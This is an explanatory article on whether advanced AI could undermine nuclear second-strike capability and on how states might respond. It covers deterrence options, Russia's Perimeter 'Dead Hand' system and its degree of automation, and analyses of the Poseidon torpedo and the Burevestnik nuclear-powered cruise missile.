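# Guaranteed nuclear retaliation as an alternative to attacking rival AI programs

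## What could a nuclear state do if it feared that a rival's AI would disarm it?

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if the state has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack and reach their targets to cause devastating damage. Writers on AI and on nuclear strategy disagree about whether advanced AI could take that capability away from a nuclear-armed state. A government that feared losing it to a rival's AI might attack the rival's AI program before that happened. It might instead make its own retaliation so certain that trying to disarm it would be pointless.

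The idea of second-strike capability dates from the 1950s. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) disputed the assumption, held by many Western commentators, that a few hydrogen bombs were enough to prevent a war. One journalist had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand warheads. Wohlstetter replied that the enemy would attack the bombers first. Even if they were kept at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, each would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. He listed six requirements for a force that can retaliate. It must operate in peacetime at an affordable cost, while dealing with the problem of accidents and false alarms. It must also survive the enemy's attack, receive a decision to retaliate, have enough fuel to reach enemy territory, get past the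 defences there, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated.

A state that overcomes those obstacles is much safer, even if it is weak in other respects. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, as James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). If a government lost this protection, a rival could threaten it with nuclear weapons without fearing retaliation.

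The AI in question is usually more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. The exact definitions vary. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) uses the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which is AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation, who contributed another chapter to Kreps and colleagues, adds that the AI must be able to improve itself autonomously.

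### Three ways to remove a second-strike capability

An attacker can destroy the victim's weapons, cut the chain of command that would order their use, or intercept whatever the victim launches. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed all three in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast on AI risk.

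Military planners call strikes on nuclear forces counterforce. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack, nuclear or not, meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate. It has to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and silos at nearly the same time, and states arrange their forces to make that difficult. The United States spreads its weapons across land-based missiles, submarines and aircraft. Russia and China move some of theirs around on trucks. Submarines are the hardest to find, because seawater blocks radar and modern boats are very quiet, and one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. AI might help an attacker find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar, and find mobile launchers by searching satellite images faster than human analysts can.

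Strategists disagree about how much of an arsenal a disarming strike must destroy to be worthwhile. According to Winter-Levy, most academic theorists think that destroying 90 percent achieves little, because the remaining tenth could still devastate the attacker. American policy has long put more weight on limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A state whose rival takes the second view has reason to worry well before the rival can find all of its submarines.

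An attacker could also leave the weapons intact and stop the order to fire them. That order travels through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links that a state uses to order and carry out a nuclear launch. Lalwani puts the American network at more than 150 separate systems, while Iskander Rehman (2025), in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, cites an estimate of more than 250. AI might find flaws in an NC3 network's software that would let an attacker blind early-warning sensors or delay an order while hunting for the launchers. Another way to stop the order is decapitation, which means killing the leaders who can order retaliation or cutting them off from their forces. Goldstein and Salib point out that the United States is exposed to decapitation because, as far as the public knows, only the president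 can order a launch.

Missile defence is meant to intercept missiles after launch. Lalwani says that American interceptors could probably stop a lone intercontinental missile, but that their success rate would fall sharply against a barrage, and that decoys cost much less than interceptors. AI might help by telling warheads from decoys and by making interceptors cheaper to design. Fearon doubts that AI could make any of this reliable enough for a state to risk a war on it. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the main obstacle has been expense, and that AI could reduce it.

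### Striking first and striking back

A preventive attack, such as Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack is made in the belief that the enemy is about to strike, which is how Israel justified destroying the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967. Mueller notes in Kreps and colleagues that a pre-emptive war may be lawful, while a merely preventive one usually is not. Bombing a data centre because the models trained there might one day locate the attacker's submarines would be preventive, since the attacker could not point to an imminent strike.

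A state can also choose when to retaliate and who can authorize it. It could ride out an attack, which means absorbing the strike and then retaliating with the forces that survive. In Britain, which keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, a submarine commander who concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country opens a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may have ordered a nuclear response.

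Launch on warning means launching when sensors report incoming missiles, before they land. If satellites detected the flare of Russian missiles leaving their silos, an American president who chose to launch on warning would have to give the order in less than half an hour, which is roughly how long the missiles would take to reach the United States.

Predelegation authorizes subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. The United States has delegated authority to lower-level commanders at various points, according to Austin Long of MIT, who wrote a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The British letter comes close to predelegation because the commander must judge whether the conditions hold.

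A dead hand is a system that launches, or passes on the authority to launch, when leaders can no longer give the order. The best-known example is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built to counter American missiles. Long describes it as semi-automated, because once someone had activated it and certain conditions held, it would enable a launch without further action by the leadership. In his account, it appealed to Soviet leaders because they had no clear line of succession and did not trust their officers enough to delegate launch authority to them.

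### The choices open to a fearful state

A state that expects a rival's AI to disarm it can attack the AI program, hide and multiply its own weapons, launch sooner, automate retaliation, build delivery systems that the rival cannot intercept, or negotiate. It can do several of these at once.

The state could attack the rival's AI program, the source of the danger. According to Mueller, it could target laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them, by means ranging from missiles to hacking, sabotage and assassination. Pimpale argues that an attack has to come early, because once the rival's lead is large enough, it has already trained the models that matter. If the rival also has nuclear weapons, a large, open strike on its AI industry could start the war that the attacker hoped to avoid. A small, deniable act of sabotage is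 less likely to provoke nuclear retaliation, but Mueller expects that attacks subtle enough to conceal may also do less damage.

A state can make a disarming strike harder by building more weapons and hiding them, often with simple methods. Lalwani and Winter-Levy mention netting over roads, dummy launchers, and underwater speakers that play recordings of a submarine. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that missile submarines could patrol Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where no enemy vessel could hunt them. Whether a state can keep this up depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each additional weapon on the other side. In Pimpale's example from missile defence, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender cannot afford to keep up. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000, a lagging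 state that builds more missiles only bankrupts itself. The ratio has favoured the attacker before. Wohlstetter observed that an extra American bomber base cost far more than the extra weapon the Soviet Union would need to destroy it. Netting and decoys are cheap, though, so the reversal Pimpale describes is less of a threat to a state that relies on deception than to one that builds more silos and submarines.

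Launching sooner saves missiles that an attack would otherwise destroy in their silos. A state that already has good sensors needs no new weapons to do this, but its leaders would have only minutes to judge whether an alarm is real. Submarines that fire missiles on a flattened path could shorten the time further, to about ten minutes over 2,000 kilometres by Pimpale's figures.

A state that fears decapitation can arrange for retaliation to go ahead without its leaders, by predelegating launch authority or by building a dead hand. Goldstein and Salib think that nuclear states might resort to both if AGI seemed about to neutralise their arsenals. They imagine systems that would launch automatically unless someone sent a coded cancellation at regular intervals. North Korea has already moved some way in this direction, at least in words, by declaring in 2022 that a nuclear strike would follow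 "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command system.

A state that fears missile defence can change how it delivers its warheads. Fearon's examples include manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, weapons that fly part of an orbit before coming down, and small bombs smuggled into the enemy's country in advance. Russia appears to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, partly because of American missile defences and the American withdrawal from the treaty that had limited them. Such weapons help only against interception, so a torpedo would still be useless if the enemy destroyed it in port or if the order to launch it never arrived.

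Negotiation could in principle address the whole problem. A treaty might cap surveillance satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. Pimpale doubts that the leading state would sign, since it would give up an advantage and get little in return. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also contributors to Kreps and colleagues, point out that verification would be difficult too, because civilian and military AI are often the same thing and inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. Restraint could also be less formal. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a response to a proposal that great powers threaten each other's AI projects, instead recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

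If a state can make retaliation certain by protecting its own nuclear forces instead of attacking its rival, it loses its strongest military reason for a preventive attack. But each protective measure covers only some of the dangers, and several make an accident more likely. Winter-Levy's examples are launchers that drive faster to avoid detection and launch authority given to junior commanders. A measure that helps a force survive an attack or receive its orders can thus make it fail Wohlstetter's first hurdle, safe operation in peacetime. A government may also fear that a rival with AGI will win proxy wars abroad, and Goldstein and Salib argue that a nuclear arsenal would do little to prevent that.

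### Acting on a capability that may never arrive

A state can take any of these steps even if the technology it fears never exists. Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than the pace of progress toward it. Pimpale expects governments to enlarge arsenals, shorten decision times and rely more on launch on warning before any rival has finished building the satellites and interceptors needed for a disarming strike.

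Poseidon is some evidence for this. Russia went ahead with the weapon, which is designed to get around American missile defence, even though that defence has never been able to stop a large Russian attack. Winter-Levy says that even a system costing around $3.5 trillion over twenty years might block only an arsenal the size of North Korea's. Russia's decision may have been foolish, or it may have been prudent, because a new weapon takes many years to develop and a state that waits for proof that it needs one may start too late.

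A state would struggle to prove that a rival had gained a military advantage from AI. In 1949 American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test, but some senior officials, including President Truman, were still slow to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb. In his Modern War Institute essay, Rehman expects the first deployment of a superintelligence to leave no comparable physical trace. Some military gains would be just as hard to detect. Winter-Levy says that if the United States used AI to get more out of intelligence it already collects, its adversaries might not know that anything had changed. Without proof, a government might assume the worst out of caution or do nothing out of complacency.

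American writers mostly discuss the case in which China faces an American lead in AI, and China could well be complacent about it. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then copy it, in which case an attack would only hinder them. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reports that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Leaders who share that doubt have little reason to bomb American data centres, or to build a dead hand to guard against the AI developed there.

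## How does Russia's Perimeter system work?

Perimeter is a system for getting a nuclear launch order to missiles after an attack has killed Russia's leaders or cut them off from their forces. Russia inherited it from the Soviet Union and still operates it. Its best-known parts are command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the launch order as they fly over the country.

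In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Pavel Podvig (2026), a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, distinguishes between "Perimeter" and "Dead Hand", which many writers treat as two names for the same thing. He uses "Perimeter" only for the command rockets and their supporting equipment, which form one of several backup channels for a launch order. He uses "Dead Hand" for the wider Soviet approach to nuclear command, under which a reserve command post could order retaliation without hearing from Moscow. People who argue about whether Perimeter is automatic are often talking about different parts of this arrangement.

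### Why the Soviet leadership wanted it

Soviet nuclear command was so centralized that an attacker might have prevented retaliation by destroying a few command posts. In *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (2026), the exiled Russian businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky writes that planners began work on Perimeter in the 1970s because they feared such an attack. Khodorkovsky founded the Dossier Center, one of three organisations that investigated a Russian command bunker in 2026. He cites Jeffrey Lewis, an American nonproliferation expert, who thinks Soviet leaders always feared that the hierarchy beneath them would collapse if they died.

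Soviet leaders also had very little time. In a 2019 post on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig explains that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, could not rely on two different kinds of sensor to detect an attack. Its engineers had to assume that the first warheads might land before anyone in Moscow made a decision. The problem grew worse in late 1983, when the United States began stationing Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners feared that these accurate missiles could hit command posts within about ten minutes.

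The journalist Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed veterans of the Soviet programme for *Wired*, puts more weight on Ronald Reagan. In *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), he writes that Moscow became convinced that the new American leadership was willing to start a nuclear war, and that Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space deepened the fear. This may explain why the project seemed urgent in the early 1980s, but it cannot explain how it began. Reagan took office in 1981, and a poster found by the Dossier Center, on the history of the military unit that runs the bunker, dates the first proposals for a command post of "absolute" protection to 1975–1980.

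The designers considered making retaliation fully automatic. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 reference book that Podvig edited, describes the original plan. The national leader, as supreme commander, could activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack. The command rockets would then launch by themselves unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. Retaliation would go ahead if the leaders died, but they could cancel it if the warning turned out to be false. Goldstein and Salib's imagined system of coded cancellations works in much the same way. The Soviet authorities rejected the original plan because they might have been unable to stop the process once it had started.

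The idea still had some supporters. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained in an internal memo that officials were neglecting a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system". Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006) includes a copy. The memo is good evidence that the Soviet Union was not running a fully automatic system then, since Belyakov is unlikely to have asked for something the country already had.

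### When it was tested and entered service

Most accounts, including Khodorkovsky's, say that Perimeter entered service in January 1985. The fullest chronology is in *System "Perimeter"*, an anonymous article in Military Review. According to this article, engineers finished work on the command rocket in March 1982. In November 1984 they launched one in a test, and its signal made an R-36M, a heavy intercontinental missile, take off. Perimeter entered service two months later.

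*Dead Hand's nuclear revenge*, an opinion article in the Tanzanian newspaper The Citizen, says the system went on duty in 1983 instead. That is before the November 1984 test, so January 1985 is more plausible. The date of the first test depends on what counts as a test. The command rocket first flew on its own in 1979, and the 1984 launch tested whether it could launch another missile.

### From the first warning to the launch

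When satellites and radars report a missile attack, the supreme commander can start the sequence by issuing what Russian officers call a preliminary command. This connects the parts of the command system so that a launch order can pass through them, and probably releases some safety locks, but it does not launch anything. At about the same time, he can authorize the central command post, or a reserve one, to order retaliation by itself if certain conditions hold, which is a form of predelegation. Computers do much of the work leading up to the decision. If there are enough signs of an attack, they may even send the warning to the highest level without waiting for officers to confirm it.

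Accounts differ on when Russia's leaders would activate Perimeter. Thompson describes a system that lay "semi-dormant" until a high official switched it on in a crisis, while Khodorkovsky writes that leaders had to activate it after detecting an attack. According to Podvig's chapter, the supreme commander would normally wait for a warning but could issue the preliminary command earlier if the forces were already on high alert.

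Sensors must then automatically detect nuclear explosions on national territory. Thompson lists seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* lists light sensors instead of radiation sensors, and Podvig's chapter mentions only seismic signals and "other effects". All three describe a search for nuclear explosions, which an attack with other weapons would not produce.

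The equipment must also confirm that the command post has lost contact with the leadership. In Thompson's version, it checks for a working link to the war room of the General Staff, the military high command. If the link still works and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, on the assumption that someone in Moscow is still alive to give the order.

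If the link has failed, the decision passes to the officers on duty in a hardened bunker. Thompson stresses that this departs far from normal practice, because it bypasses layers of command and gives launch authority to whoever is on shift. Beudot says three officers are on duty there. They would use the command post's own authorization codes, so they would not need one from Moscow.

Beudot also puts the bunker under the Ural Mountains in 1985, which is doubtful. Construction there began only in 1982. Bruce Blair, an American nuclear expert and former missile launch officer, described an earlier arrangement that used radio stations near Moscow. He thought the Ural site later replaced these stations because they had become vulnerable.

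Once the officers give the order, most of the remaining steps are automatic. The command rockets take off and broadcast the launch order and authorization codes for 20 to 50 minutes. A missile in a silo can launch as soon as it receives the signal, even if its crew is dead. Submarines and bombers can probably receive the signal too, directly or through relay stations, but their crews would still have to carry out the order.

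Russia has replaced the rockets several times. The first were based in silos. The later Gorn and Sirena rockets used the bodies of the Pioneer and Topol missiles and travelled on mobile launchers. Khodorkovsky reports that a successor based on the newer Yars missile was due by 2025.

### How automatic is it?

Blair made the system public in 1993. In a later article he wrote that its rockets could launch almost the entire Russian missile force "without human intervention". His source was Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command. Yarynich later made clear that people in a protected command post still made the final decision. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) likewise describes duty officers in a bunker. Podvig thinks Blair confused a missile's ability to launch without help from its crew with a machine's ability to decide to retaliate.

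These accounts are less independent than they look. Blair, Hoffman and Thompson all relied heavily on Yarynich, and Podvig's chapter cites both Blair and Yarynich. Belyakov's memo matters because it comes from inside the Soviet government and was not written for outsiders.

Podvig's position has shifted slightly. In 2006 he wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". Twenty years later he wrote that the system could have been run in automatic mode in the 1980s. Both statements can be true if the equipment could have worked without the officers but nobody ran it that way, and Podvig knows of no document showing that anyone did.

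The newest evidence comes from Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to work on modernizing it. Khalin has written that Russia can now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In automated mode, an officer makes the final decision. In automatic mode, the leadership switches the system on beforehand, and it then retaliates without any further human decision once its conditions are met.

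Khodorkovsky considers the difference between an officer and an automatic circuit enormous, because an officer can hesitate and check the information again. Podvig considers it small, because an officer deep inside a mountain who turns a key whenever a red light comes on adds little to a circuit that does the same. Officers do not always behave that way, though. Yarynich described how missile forces headquarters once sent a preliminary command by mistake, and only one missile division raised its readiness, while the others recognized the error. But this happened in peacetime, when the officers had good reason to suspect a fault. An officer whose instruments show nuclear explosions and whose line to Moscow is dead would have much less reason to doubt the order.

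### What is known of its status

In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. Thompson had said much the same in 2009 in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, adding that the system was on lower alert than during the Cold War.

In September 2026 the Dossier Center, *The Sunday Times* and the Danish outlet Danwatch reported a large expansion of a bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. The Russian military calls the bunker Object 1335. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) draws on more than two million procurement documents and describes purchases between 2018 and 2024, including over 600 kilometres of electric cable. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead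 Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) adds that the investigators counted about 20,000 tonnes of steel and at least 24 underground chambers. The main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart.

The documents are strong evidence of construction, but they do not show that Russia revived a dormant system. Podvig says Russia never switched the system off, and that the unit's own chronology shows the bunker operating well before the latest work. Russian officers have described the modernization in print. Khalin wrote in 2022 that the military was preparing to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental duty at the site, and a Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023. That date probably refers to the new equipment.

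Lewis reads the expansion as a sign that Russia worries about growing American capabilities. Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence at a Norwegian military academy, cites the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran, although the purchases began years before those attacks. Podvig sees no sign of unusual fear, because any nuclear state needs a command system that can survive an attack.

Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, made the best-known recent reference to the system by a Russian official. On 31 July 2025, during an online quarrel with Donald Trump, he wrote on Telegram that Trump should remember how dangerous the "nonexistent" Dead Hand could be. Trump responded the next day by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "the appropriate regions", although Medvedev had revealed nothing about how the system worked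 or whether it was active.

### Does a guarantee calm leaders?

Perimeter's designers say that it made war less likely. A leader who believes that missiles will arrive in minutes and destroy any chance of retaliation has a strong reason to launch on warning, even though the warning may be false. If retaliation will go ahead whatever happens in Moscow, the leader can wait. Yarynich told Thompson that the system took "unique responsibility" away from politicians and the military. Alexander Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's Soviet informants, said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads".

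Some support comes from Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons programmes. In handwritten notes on Podvig's book, Khromov wrote that the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning and would order retaliation only after nuclear explosions on its own territory. Leaders who received a warning could issue the preliminary command and wait, because that command did nothing irreversible. Podvig thinks the Soviet Union could probably have coped with a few missiles launched at it by accident under this arrangement, without firing back.

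By the early 1970s, more than ten years before Perimeter entered service, the Soviet Union mainly planned to ride out an attack. Hardened silos, reserve command posts and the preliminary command already gave leaders some reason to wait. Perimeter strengthened that reason by making an order more likely to reach the missiles.

Perimeter also did not stop the Soviet military from preparing to fire quickly. In the early 1980s, while engineers were finishing Perimeter, the Soviet Union began a programme to make it possible to launch missiles after the first warheads had landed but before the rest arrived. This included hardening the R-36M2 missile so that it could fly through a nuclear mushroom cloud. According to Khromov, the programme cost as much as building the hardened silos had in the early 1970s. He thought that having both this option and Perimeter made an attacker less confident of success.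 Even so, Soviet leaders would have had less need for the faster option if they had felt safe waiting.

Perimeter protects the launch order but not the missiles. A leader who expects to lose most of them in their silos still has a reason to fire early, however certain the order is to get through. Decades after Perimeter entered service, Vladimir Putin described a scenario that resembles launch on warning, though Podvig doubts that Russian practice has changed. The designers' argument is therefore most convincing for a state whose weapons are likely to survive and whose main fear is decapitation.

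### Can a secret system deter?

Perimeter could not have deterred an American president in 1986 who did not know that it existed. The same objection applies to the doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, which the Soviet Union builds but fails to announce. Blair and Yarynich began writing about Perimeter only in 1993. Even in 2009, former senior officials at the State Department and the White House told Thompson that they had never heard of it. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, responded that he hoped the Soviets had been "more sensible than that". Belyakov seems to have understood the problem, because his memo proposed that the leadership notify the adversary when it activated the automatic system.

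The objection does not apply to the designers' argument, because if the purpose was to calm Soviet leaders, only Soviet leaders needed to know about the system. American planners could also doubt that decapitation would work without knowing about the command rockets. According to Danwatch, Western intelligence agencies had watched the mountain in the Urals since the Cold War, and they could have guessed that a deeply buried command post was there to order retaliation. Secrecy also made the system harder to attack, and the Soviet Union may have valued that protection more than any extra deterrence from announcing it.

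Perimeter's existence is no longer secret, and media in Russia and Belarus now advertise it. *Russia Has Modernised the Perimeter Nuclear Retaliation System* (Yesina, 2026) relayed the bunker investigation in the Russian government's newspaper. On state television's website, *Expert Khodaryonok Explained the Purpose of Russia's Perimeter System* (Tyulyubaeva, 2026) quoted the military analyst Mikhail Khodaryonok as saying that an enemy who hoped to paralyse Russia's leaders and escape retaliation would never succeed. In December 2026 the Belarusian state outlet SB News called Perimeter's existence "a confirmed fact" in *Insurance against apocalypse*.

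An adversary does not know whether Russia would use the automatic mode. That uncertainty may deter an attacker who assumes it would, but it does less to deter one who believes the officers in the bunker would refuse to fire.

### American command rockets and British letters

The United States built command rockets too. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS), which it retired in 1991, used Minuteman missiles with radio transmitters in place of warheads. A command post would load a recorded message into the transmitter, and the missile would broadcast it to bomber, submarine and missile crews. Those crews still had to check that the message was genuine and carry out the launch themselves, whereas a Soviet silo missile could respond to the signal without its crew.

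The United States also had sensors that could detect nuclear explosions around the world. It never connected them to ERCS to make retaliation automatic because, Thompson writes, it feared accidents. ERCS could transmit an order when communication lines were broken, but someone with the authority to give that order had to be alive. To make this more likely, the Air Force kept a general airborne in a command aircraft at all times from 1961 to 1990.

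Britain uses letters of last resort to prepare for an attack that kills its leaders. A new prime minister writes one for each of the country's four missile submarines, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. The prime minister can reportedly tell the commander to retaliate, hold fire, use his own judgement or put the submarine under an ally's command. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, the commander checks, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting before opening the letter.

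Britain doesn't need explosion sensors or command rockets for this, because a submarine at sea should survive an attack on London and its crew can fire without a code from shore. The commander can also take days to find out what has happened, while officers in a Soviet bunker might have had less than an hour. Britain publicly acknowledges the letters but keeps their contents secret. An attacker therefore knows in advance that killing the prime minister may not prevent retaliation, but it can't be sure that retaliation will follow, since the letter may tell the commander not to fire.

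## What do Poseidon and Burevestnik add to a retaliatory force?

Poseidon and Burevestnik are meant to get nuclear warheads past the enemy's defences after someone has given a launch order, whereas Perimeter is meant to get that order to Russia's missiles. Burevestnik is a cruise missile, and Poseidon is a torpedo about as long as two city buses. Both are designed to run on small nuclear reactors, which give them far more range than a fuel tank could.

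Vladimir Putin presented Poseidon and Burevestnik in March 2018 among six new weapons. According to *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026), he said the United States could not intercept them. Russia designed them to get around interceptors, and AI had no part in it. Putin's description calls for some caution because Russia also called the Kinzhal, another of the six, impossible to intercept, and Ukraine says it has since shot some down.

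### How Burevestnik flies

An ordinary cruise missile has a small jet engine. A compressor squeezes the incoming air, and burning fuel heats it in a chamber called the combustor. The hot air expands through a turbine, which drives the compressor, and then produces thrust as it leaves the back of the engine. In a nuclear-powered missile, a reactor replaces the combustor.

The reactor can heat the air in two ways. In a direct cycle, air flows through narrow channels in the reactor core and touches the hot fuel elements. This design is light and simple, but it makes the exhaust radioactive. In an indirect cycle, a fluid such as molten metal or helium carries heat from the core to a heat exchanger, which warms the air. This keeps the air from touching the fuel, but the extra equipment makes the engine heavier and more complicated.

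The most detailed public analysis of the missile is *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (June 2026), by Hecla and Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They worked mainly from videos released by the Russian defence ministry. They identified a workbench, a fire extinguisher and a pallet truck in the factory footage and used the manufacturers' dimensions for these objects to work out the missile's size. They estimated that it is about 9.5 metres long, with a wingspan of 5.6 metres.

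To estimate the missile's speed, they tracked puffs of black smoke from its booster rockets. The puffs soon hang almost still in the air, so how fast the missile pulls away from them gives its airspeed. They calculated 0.79 times the speed of sound, plus or minus 0.13. The blunt body and long, slightly swept wings also suit a subsonic missile.

Hecla and Kemp then estimated how much power the missile needs. They put its mass at about 3.3 tonnes, based on thirteen missiles of similar shape. They used the mass and the drag to calculate that it needs about 3.45 kilonewtons of thrust to cruise. Each kilonewton takes roughly 1.25 megawatts of heat, so the reactor must supply about 4.3 megawatts. Climbing and sharp turns near the target could take more than 15 megawatts, and the missile might burn some chemical fuel to help.

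These figures almost rule out a ramjet, which many earlier accounts had assumed. A ramjet has no compressor and relies on its forward speed to compress the air, so it works badly below the speed of sound. It would need more than 50 megawatts to keep this missile flying, and a reactor small enough to fit would need three to five times the power density of any known air-cooled reactor. Hecla and Kemp think a direct-cycle turbojet is the most likely engine. TWZ's *Here Is How Russia's Skyfall Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Actually Works* reports that they consider the direct cycle "almost certain", but their study's conclusion leaves an indirect cycle possible.

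The study assumes that the videos show the real missile and that the missile flies mostly on nuclear heat. The study is therefore good evidence that a reactor of the right size could power such a missile, but it cannot establish that a reactor has powered one.

In October 2025 Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, told Putin that Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, which works out to an average of about 930 km/h. Hecla and Kemp estimate its speed at 0.79 times the speed of sound, which is about 970 km/h in mild air at sea level and less in Arctic cold. The claim is therefore at least physically consistent with the videos.

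Fuel would hardly limit such a flight, since fifteen hours at 4.3 megawatts would use only about three grams of uranium. Heat and radiation would damage the engine and electronics long before the uranium ran out. Hecla and Kemp expect the missile to last for tens to hundreds of hours. At 930 km/h, it could circle the Earth in 43 hours.

The United States considered similar weapons during the Cold War. One design study proposed putting a reactor in the Snark, a subsonic cruise missile, so that it could fly for up to 200 hours. In the 1960s, Project Pluto worked on a missile that was supposed to fly at treetop height at three and a half times the speed of sound, dropping nuclear weapons on targets hours or even days apart. Engineers ran a full-size 460-megawatt version of its ramjet, a type of engine suited to that speed, on the ground. Its heat output was about a hundred times what Hecla and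 Kemp estimate for Burevestnik. Hecla and Kemp write that Congress saw no well-defined military purpose for either project. Scientific American's *Here’s How a Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Works* (2025) says the United States abandoned Pluto because it was too risky to be worthwhile.

### How Poseidon works

Much less is known about Poseidon. *Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear Autonomous Torpedo demystified*, from the submarine website Covert Shores, warns that much of the published analysis is speculation. The project became public in 2015, when Russian state television filmed Putin meeting military commanders and showed a slide about an underwater drone called Status-6. *Russia’s Status-6 Nuclear Submarine Drone (Poseidon)*, from the Polish research institute PISM, gives the drone's planned range as 10,000 kilometres.

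Naval News' *Russia's New 'Poseidon' Super-Weapon* reconstructs the inside of the torpedo from images Russia released. The reactor boils water to drive a steam turbine, as in a nuclear submarine. Lemmer's *Poseidon*, a briefing from the Hertie School in Berlin, gives a diameter of 1.5 to 2 metres, a maximum depth of 1,000 metres and a probable warhead of 2 megatons, though the warhead could be larger.

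Vesti, a Russian state news site, has published a speed of up to 200 km/h for Poseidon. A torpedo that fast would probably need supercavitation, which means travelling inside a bubble of gas that reduces drag. Covert Shores' *Poseidon Torpedo Supercavitation* argues that Poseidon's nose is too blunt for this and that it lacks the necessary gas generators. It suggests 60 knots, or about 110 km/h, while Lemmer suggests 70 knots, or 130 km/h. At those lower speeds, Poseidon would take three to four days to cover 10,000 kilometres. Releasing it from a submarine 3,000 kilometres from the target would cut the journey to about a day.

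Russia has one submarine in service that can carry Poseidon, the *Belgorod*, and is testing a second, the *Khabarovsk*. The *Khabarovsk* can reportedly carry six of the torpedoes (Nilsen 2026, *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*). It is the first of three planned in its class, and its hull is a shortened version of the Borei, Russia's newest type of ballistic missile submarine. Lemmer cites Russian media reports of a plan for 30 Poseidons on four submarines.

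### What slowness means for retaliation and recall

Burevestnik would take almost nine hours to fly 8,000 kilometres directly, and longer if it detoured to avoid radar, whereas a ballistic missile's flight takes half an hour.

A state that has ridden out an attack can accept this delay. It no longer has to rush to destroy enemy missiles on the ground, and its threat still deters if the enemy believes the weapon will eventually arrive. Nilsen describes Poseidon as a weapon for use after the first exchange of warheads. But the delay would also give the enemy hours or days to search for the weapon, evacuate coastal cities, or threaten further strikes unless Russia recalled the weapon. Wohlstetter included evacuated targets in his list of obstacles.

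A slow weapon could also give leaders time to correct a mistake. No one can recall a ballistic missile after launch. If an officer launched Burevestnik because of a false warning and discovered the error two hours later, leaders would still have several hours to stop it, provided it could receive a message. Hecla and Kemp say that public information about its command and control is extremely limited, so outsiders do not know whether it can.

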